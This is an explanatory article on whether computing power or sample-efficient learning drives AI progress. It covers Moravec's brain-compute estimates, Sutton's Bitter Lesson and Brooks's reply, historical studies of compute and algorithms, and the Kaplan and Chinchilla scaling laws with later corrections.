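# Computing Power and Sample-Efficient Learning in AI Progress

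## What do computing power, data and sample efficiency mean?

Most of today's AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from data, and this learning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers have very quickly increased both the data and the computing power they use. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. The models have improved greatly over the same period. Yet they need far more text than a child does to learn a language, and machines that learn to play games or drive cars need far more practice than people do.

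Researchers and commentators disagree about what follows from this. Some think that computing power drives progress and that more of it will bring more progress. Others think the priority should be getting machines to learn more from each example. Some add that machines would need fewer examples if they perceived the world better, through sight, sound and touch as well as text. They disagree partly because "data" and "efficiency" can each refer to several quantities.

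### How training works and what it costs

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The formula contains N adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. To train the model, developers run text through it and compare each prediction with the token that came next. A procedure then calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, and D is the number of tokens used.

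Models are usually judged by their loss, which is their average prediction error on text they have not seen. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, and its unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how to estimate it. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

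C = 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is approximate because the rule leaves out some parts of the calculation. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while the paper puts the true figure at 5.76 × 10²³. That error is small compared with the differences between training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

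The D in the formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) expresses D as the number of distinct tokens times the number of passes over them. A developer can therefore increase compute without new data by repeating the same text or enlarging the model.

In practice, though, more compute has usually meant more data as well. Epoch AI's tables list OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of compute and about 370 billion units of text, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 16 trillion units. Compute rose about 120-fold between the two models and data about 43-fold. An improvement credited to more compute can therefore often be credited to more data too, and a list of released models cannot by itself separate the two effects.

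### Saving data and saving compute

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level. It is easy to assume that they go together, since a learner that gets more from each example ought to finish sooner. They need not, and they can even move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case of two methods that arrive at the same loss:

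| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Method B | 10 billion | 5 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Method B is more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. It needs a quarter of the data, but its model is ten times larger and uses ten times as much compute per token, so it needs 2.5 times the compute in total.

Which method is better depends on whether compute or data is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) distinguishes settings where text is plentiful and compute is the constraint from settings where text has run out and extra compute only allows repeated passes over the same tokens. A developer with the whole web to draw on would choose method A, while one with five billion tokens of medical records and no prospect of more would have to choose B.

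Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and beat it on nearly every test, so its training method was more compute-efficient. But it used a model a quarter of the size and more than four times as many tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made the opposite trade in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but setting no limit on compute. They estimate that a standard training recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one. That figure is an extrapolation to models of unlimited size and number, so the full gain is unachievable in practice, and 200 million tokens is a very small dataset by current standards. Still, the direction of the effect is clear enough, and it agrees with an older result of Kaplan and colleagues that larger models reach the same loss from fewer tokens. To some extent, then, using more compute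 can improve sample efficiency.

Token counts can mislead when comparing models with people, because developers often use many more tokens than the model needed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that gets the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and explains that developers deliberately go far beyond it to make a small model that is cheap to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B has as many parameters as Chinchilla, but according to Epoch AI it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many. That figure reflects a business decision about running costs at least as much as how slowly the model learns.

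Effective compute puts better methods and bigger budgets on a single scale. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency over a reference method. If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did, then 10²⁴ FLOP spent on the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴. In the invented example, if A is the reference, B's 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP has an effective compute of only 1.2 × 10²⁰. B is therefore a step backwards in effective compute, even though it is a fourfold advance when measured in tokens.

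The essay discusses two weaknesses in this definition. It treats the gain as a single number, though a method may save more at large budgets than at small ones. It also fits distillation somewhat poorly, because distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

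Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. It can come from better data as well as better algorithms. A company that throws out junk text and pays experts to write good examples will make software progress, perhaps a lot, even if its models learn no more from a given example than before.

### Three kinds of learning, three ways of counting

So far, "sample" has meant a token of text in the main training run, where a model starts from random parameters. People also speak of sample efficiency when a trained model learns a new task, either through a little further training or through in-context learning, in which a user puts instructions or a few examples into the input and the parameters don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes this "test-time sample efficiency" from efficiency in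 the main training run. The distinction is necessary because the same model can need hundreds of billions of tokens to learn language but only a handful of examples to learn a new format for answering questions.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward or doesn't, and adjusts. The samples are actions or whole attempts, which the system produces itself. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay arguing against today's learning methods, points out that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If a computer can check the answers, more compute can produce more data in the form of extra attempts, so poor sample efficiency mainly means that training needs more compute. If each attempt needs a real robot or a patient, poor sample efficiency limits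 learning much more severely.

We can therefore infer little about one kind of learning from a ratio measured in another. "A thousand times less efficient than a person" could refer to words read, examples seen or buttons pressed.

### Why prior knowledge changes the count

Prior knowledge is what a learner already knows or assumes before it sees the examples being counted. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps. They gave forty people an unfamiliar game with no instructions, in which a figure has to climb ladders and avoid enemies to reach a princess. The players took just under a minute, or about 3,000 key presses. Another forty people played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed about 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement-learning program needed about 4 million for either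 version, because it started with no knowledge of what objects such as ladders look like or do.

The human advantage falls from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold when the experimenters change the game's graphics, even though people's ability to learn is unchanged. In a larger game, with 120 players for each version, the researchers hid all the visual clues about objects that they had studied, and the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to 20. Players could still use much of their prior knowledge, such as that objects fall downwards and the left key moves the figure left. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 600-fold gap comes from such knowledge and how much from a better way of learning. It also used a program from 2017. But it does show that a raw count of samples reflects both prior knowledge and the way of learning.

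*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) extends this into a general warning that a fair test of learning has to control for both data and built-in knowledge, because skill can come from either. A program could store every situation it has seen with the right action and, in a new situation, look up the most similar one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game without learning anything that helps with a different one. A programmer can also write the knowledge in by hand, as with the chess computer Deep Blue.

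It is hard to say what learning from scratch means for a human being. A newborn inherits the results of evolution, which could be counted as a very long training run. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues in response that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. This is a good argument against the idea that babies inherit something like a trained model. It is weaker against the idea that they inherit a few very useful assumptions, such as that the world consists of objects that persist, because such assumptions take little space and may greatly reduce the data a child needs.

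A learner's sample efficiency on a new task depends on whether earlier learning is counted. A model that learns a task from three examples has already been trained on trillions of tokens, which may have included very similar tasks. Similarly, a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours after sixteen years of moving around in the physical world.

A system that learns from its own attempts learns nothing until it gets a reward, so it has to succeed by luck before it can improve. If prior knowledge gives it a one-in-ten chance per attempt, it will need about ten attempts to get its first success. With the same learning method but a one-in-a-million chance, it will need about a million.

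### Three claims to test separately

The dispute over whether computing power or learning efficiency matters most can be split into three claims, any of which could be true while another is false.

- Growth in compute drives progress. If so, the same methods with a larger budget should give most of the improvement that developers have seen, and models built with a fixed budget should improve only slowly. One complication is that compute can act through data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* holds that better data has driven recent gains, but also that developers spend large amounts of compute on producing it.

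- Learning efficiency is the bottleneck. This goes further than the observation that machines learn less from each example than people do. The same essay accepts that a developer can train a model very wastefully and still profit, because it trains once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. For inefficiency to be a bottleneck, there must be important tasks for which enough data can't be had at any reasonable price. Robotics is the essay's candidate: a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. The claim predicts that progress will lag where examples are scarce, however much compute developers apply.

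- Better perception would relieve the bottleneck. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggested contact with the physical world as one possible remedy for poor sample efficiency, and better algorithms as another. A direct test would give a model images, video or a body, leave everything else alone, and see whether it then needs less text to reach the same level. Evidence from people bears on it too. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that those who are born blind or deaf take in much less sensory information and are just as intelligent, and so it blames the learning method and not the senses.

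## Does the history of AI show that computing power matters most?

The claim that computing power drives progress is much older than language models. Its supporters mostly argue from history, saying that AI disappointed people while computers were weak and improved once computers became powerful. They mean computing power of every kind, including what a finished program uses to choose a chess move or recognise an image, not just training compute.

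### Moravec: machines lacked raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the computers in AI laboratories with nervous systems and found them about a million times too weak to match the human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started with vision because biologists understood its early stages fairly well. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. He estimated that the brain applies a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to every point of each image, or 10 billion operations a second. A PDP-10, the usual AI laboratory computer, took 160 seconds to apply one operation to every point of a million-point image. It therefore performed about 6,000 of these operations a second, which was 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on the number of neurons and how often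 they can fire, also gave a gap of about a million times.

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. He argued that inventors struggled without a light, strong engine, but that "with enough power anything will fly" and engineers can refine the wings later. He expected that within about ten years, a million dollars would buy computing power equal to that of a human brain.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he allowed that the shortest route might include Moravec's million-fold increase, but he also used Moravec's figures to argue against him. If vision takes a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or under two days, and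 a newer model would need about nine hours. A laboratory should therefore already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. No one had done so, which suggests that something besides speed was missing.

This is a good objection, but a slow machine also slows the search for the missing ideas. A researcher who waits two days for each result can't test many of them, and Moravec had argued that faster machines would let people compare competing schemes by experiment. Computing power can therefore matter both for finding the right program and for running it.

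Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based a new estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The calculation is short:

- The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
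- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec expected home computers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2030. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose special chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction, so the check adds little support.

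The estimates also kept rising. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so the 1976 figure comes to about a million MIPS for a brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's later account of his forecasts, puts his mid-1980s estimate at the equivalent of 10 million MIPS, and by 1998 he had reached 100 million. Anders Sandberg, in a published exchange about the 1998 paper, got 10 billion by counting signals between groups of neurons, and he doubted that tissue as specialised as the retina was a fair yardstick. All these figures leave out the computing power needed for learning. Moravec expected computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's own power to do the training in a factory.

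Moravec's historical argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because funding had shrunk and laboratories bought cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, machines began to recognise ordinary speech and drive across the country. Chess programs had improved throughout, and Moravec points out that computer makers had lent their largest machines to run them, for the publicity.

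Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, gave a different explanation for why progress in some fields tracked hardware. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and image analysis because they thought computer speed limited those fields, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress in the speed-limited fields would naturally track hardware, but that doesn't show that hardware was holding back the others. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power mattered most, funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In a toy model Moravec used to answer this, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for full AI in year 20, and ten researchers with machines costing $10 million a year would have it in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error to succeed.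 He still thought computing power set the pace, but accepted that other bottlenecks would matter more in extreme cases.

### Sutton: general methods beat built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws on the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that make use of computation have always ended up far ahead of methods that rely on what people know about the task. By general methods he means search, in which a program tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning, either from data or from the program's own attempts. Both can use almost any amount of computing power.

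He gives four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with the addition of learning from games that the program played against itself.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical programs that did much more computation, and the statistical programs won.
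- In computer vision, researchers used to design detectors for edges and shapes by hand, and have since abandoned them for neural networks that learn from data.

Sutton's explanation is mainly about timing. The available computing power hardly changes within a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, but the added knowledge makes the program complicated and hard to scale up. He also thinks the world is too complex for anyone to write its contents down, so people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

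Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. According to Moravec, Deep Blue had a large database of openings and endgames, and grandmasters helped its designers tune how it scored positions. In Sutton's own account, breakthroughs came when both computing power and a way to use it were available, usually a new algorithm.

His lesson is also compatible with improving sample efficiency. A new learning method that needed a tenth of the examples would fit it, as long as the method kept improving with more computation. He objects to one way of saving data, which is to write prior knowledge into the machine by hand.

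Many people have nevertheless read the essay as an argument for ever larger language models. When Dwarkesh Patel put that reading to Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Sutton only partly agreed. He said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they may reach the limits of the text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson, just as the later program AlphaZero improved on the Go champion AlphaGo without using human games.

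Patel suggested that a language model might be the best starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Language models with added reinforcement learning had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was some evidence against him. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn what happens in the physical world. He also described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years. So Sutton's support for computing power does not mean that he endorses simply scaling up today's models.

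### Brooks: count the human work and the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days later. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) gives six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, three of them about human ingenuity. First, people designed the front end of convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition systems of the time, to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network that had to learn this would cost many times more to train. Second, people choose a suitable network and training procedure for most other problems. Third, chip designers study trained networks to find tricks that save power, then build hardware that suits only one kind of network.

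Most of this is consistent with Sutton's claim. He wants people to design methods of search and learning, which includes designing networks and chips. Convolution is a harder case, because people used it to build a fact about the visual world into networks by hand. Sutton lists it among the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep. It seems that a very broad assumption can be worth building in even if detailed knowledge isn't. By 2025 Sutton had moved closer to Brooks's view. He told Patel that when deep-learning systems generalise well, it is because researchers have found a representation that generalises well.

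A fourth reason is that people see an object as having the same colour in different lights, and they know that stop signs are red. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, because tens of millions of training images had not taught it how the colours in a photograph relate to those of the object. He adds that collecting and labelling enough images to fix this would be another way of building in human knowledge. The example shows a fault in the networks of 2019. But Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and Brooks gives no evidence that it would still be ahead after ten more years of cheaper computation. His point about labels is stronger, and Sutton later said much the same about the human text used to train language models.

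Brooks also objects that machines may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and that only very large companies can pay for the computation, which he calls unsustainable. Machines do need far more examples than people, but wasteful training can still be worthwhile. His forecast about costs has not held up so far, since developers have kept rapidly increasing training compute.

The most serious objection to Sutton's argument is that Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in what a chip can do, may be slowing. Sutton gives the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. Brooks reports that some computer architects see the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty, and that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. If computation stopped getting cheaper, researchers would have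 a fixed amount of it, which by Sutton's own reasoning is when human knowledge helps most. Higher spending can delay this, but it can't keep growing at the same rate forever. Brooks therefore wants people to judge a method by its total cost, including human work and energy.

### Computing power in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure how much of the progress in five fields came from computing power, which examples of famous victories can't show. For each field, they collected figures on performance and computing power over the years, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the improvement that goes with ten times more computing power. The "share explained" is the proportion of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, and it would be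 100% if every point lay on the line.

| Field | Data points | Change with ten times more computing power | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 for each forecast length | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
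| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

In every field, performance improved steadily as computing power grew exponentially. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. Elo is a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available points.

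The data are much better for some fields than for others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing power for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its figures looked implausible. They also removed the general trend over time from the BP result, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

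The researchers rely on tests by engineers in each field to show that computing power causes the improvement. The US weather agency, for instance, can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two, to see whether twice the computing power would make it more accurate. Such tests are convincing evidence that more computing power helps, but they don't confirm the percentages in the table. A line fitted to computing power alone also attributes to it the effects of anything else that grew at the same time. The researchers say that computing power's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

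The problem goes deeper in chess, where computing power was measured by the number of positions a program examines per second. Better programming can raise that number on the same machine. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from a machine ten times faster. At that rate, growth of 38% a year would add about 28 points a year, or three quarters of the actual improvement. With the fitted slope of 242, computing power would account for nine tenths. Weather forecasts have a similar problem, because satellites and other instruments supplied more and better observations over the same decades, so some of the apparent effect of computing power is probably due to data.

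### Better algorithms on the same hardware

One can also hold the hardware fixed and ask how much the programs improved. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. If the two simply add up, hardware was responsible for between half and two thirds of the total. MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, an announcement by the research institute that published the report, lists the fields:

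- programs that test whether a logical formula can be true
- chess and Go programs
- physics simulations
- splitting large numbers into their factors
- optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers
- some forms of machine learning

Improvements were mostly small and frequent, though Grace warns that the data were often noisy. The report is badly out of date on machine learning, the field that matters most for today's AI. In its summary of the findings, the research group AI Impacts notes that accuracy gains had been slowing in various forms of machine learning, and that the summary does not cover developments after 2013.

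Other assessments put algorithms well ahead. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, who wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The answer seems to depend a good deal on which problems people look at and how they measure improvement.

Chess allows a more direct test, because one can run a new program on an old computer. According to a 2020 analysis by Hippke, cited by Thompson and colleagues, a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, by Moravec's figures, while AI programs in 1994 typically had about 30. If the 486 was roughly typical, better software had the same effect as something like a hundred-thousand-fold increase in computing power. Hippke also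 found, in a 2021 analysis, that old chess programs play much better on modern hardware.

So better programs and better hardware each made a large difference when the other stayed the same. The 486 result is also strong evidence that computers of the early 1990s were powerful enough for champion-level chess, which supports McCarthy's view that the right program was missing. But programmers wrote the modern program decades later, after years of experiments on much faster machines, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could have found that program using only computers from 1994.

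### Why history can't settle the shares

Computing power and algorithms also affect each other's value. Computer Go improved sharply after 2006 thanks to Monte Carlo tree search, a new algorithm that judges moves by playing out many possible continuations. It gets better with more computing power, and in 2008 a program called MoGo ran on supercomputers. Crediting the improvement to either the algorithm or the hardware alone would be somewhat arbitrary.

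An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that an old method and a new one get these scores:

| | Weak computer | Powerful computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 160 |
| New method | 90 | 250 |

Switching from the old method on the weak computer to the new method on the powerful one adds 150 points. If the computer changes first, the hardware adds 60 points and the method adds 90. If the method changes first, the score falls by 10 points and the hardware then adds 160. Computing power accounts for 40% of the gain in the first calculation and 107% in the second, and both are correct. A researcher with only the weak computer would have good reason to reject the new method, since it lowers the score there. When hardware improves, people may adopt an algorithm that was of no use before, and a historical record will show computing power and algorithms improving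 together.

Research effort raises the same difficulty. Thompson and colleagues treat labour as roughly constant, and note that the US weather agency's staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. That assumption is reasonable for a weather service, but the staff figures don't show how many people were working on better forecasting methods, or on chess and Go programs. Hanson told Moravec in 1998 that he would need a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both computers and researchers, and none of these historical studies provides one.

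Hanson's worry about the choice of fields also applies to the later studies. A chess program can generate as many positions as it has time to examine, and a weather model works largely from known equations, so a shortage of examples seldom limited progress in these fields. Computing power could have been decisive there while a lack of examples held back other fields, such as robotics.

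## What do scaling laws show?

The historical records combine the effects of faster machines, better methods and more research. Language models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can use one training method to train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure how the loss changes. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results. Developers use these laws to forecast the results of an expensive training run from cheaper ones, and both sides of the dispute about computing power cite them as evidence.

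### Two laws with different advice

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of compute (C), model size (N) and amount of text (D). With enough text and a well-chosen model size, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by 11%. Loss was proportional to N^(−0.076) when only model size limited performance, and to D^(−0.095) when only the amount of text did. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

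"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

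Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for several different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, tried a range of model sizes on each, and found the size at which loss was lowest.
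- They fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs.

In the three estimates, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, where C is training compute. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally fast, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is a single comparison, and the team also made small changes to the training procedure, but the gain is large for the same compute.

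The Chinchilla team blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually during a "warm-up" and lower it towards the end. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs finished before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up step by step:

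| Set-up | Best N grows as |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | C^0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the network's last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run | C^0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with other training settings tuned for each model size | C^0.50 |

Kaplan's original figure was 0.88, which an adjustment reduced to 0.73. The schedule made little difference, and the last set-up agreed with Chinchilla without it. Most of the discrepancy came from small models, because the last layer accounts for much of their compute and the long warm-up made them use more text than they should have needed. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) got close to Kaplan's 0.73 from Chinchilla's formula by simulating small models and leaving out the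 parameters that represent the vocabulary. A few choices about how to run and measure small experiments had therefore led developers to build models several times too large.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Chinchilla's third method used this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word is never fully predictable from the words before it. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The formula assumes that every token is new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated text.

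Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

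The published paper had two faults. It rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. More seriously, the original fitting program stopped before it found the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The Chinchilla team confirmed this. The same fault produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

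At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The corrected figure matches the other two methods and the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, so the error in the formula's constants doesn't change the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reaches the same conclusion after varying the original analysis in several ways.

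### How much ten times the compute buys

The best split follows from the formula and the cost rule C = 6ND. Write D as C/(6N), so that loss depends on N alone, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Both cost the same, so there is nothing to gain by shifting the budget either way. Solving for N and D gives

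N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With these values, A/N^α and B/D^β are both proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. Their sum, the reducible loss, therefore falls at the same rate.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

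For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. For Gopher, it gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00, and most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from having too little text. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, used well, would lower the loss to about 1.92.

Using ten times the compute here means training on about three times as much new text. If a developer can't get that text, the data term stays the same no matter how large the model becomes. So the formula doesn't support the claim that compute alone drives progress.

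### A dependable route or a very expensive one?

Many developers see the laws as a dependable route to better models. There is good evidence for this view. Kaplan's trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher as predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, points out that the known laws have always implied diminishing returns, so the phrase should be kept for results worse than those laws predict. Slow improvement alone doesn't show that scaling has stopped working.

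In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same curves show terrible returns on compute, which he calls "poor but predictable scaling". With an exponent of −0.05, compute has to double twenty times to halve the loss, about a millionfold increase. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Problems that computer scientists regard as practical to solve rarely involve powers above 3. Ord also notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

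Ord's million is much larger than the 49 or 88 in the table because he uses Kaplan's law, which has no irreducible loss, and so halves the total loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, since 1.82 of its 1.97 is irreducible. The percentage of reducible loss is also an unreliable measure. E is 1.69 in one fit and 1.82 in the other, a difference larger than half of Chinchilla's whole reducible loss by either fit. But Ord's main point holds on any of these measures, because each equal step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one.

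Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. Companies could increase their spending thousands of times over, and a small improvement in quality may be worth a great deal of money. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he is neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold, and argues that scaling could stall in practice even if they do. His view that moving along the curve is expensive is therefore compatible with the developers' view that the curve is predictable, and both are correct.

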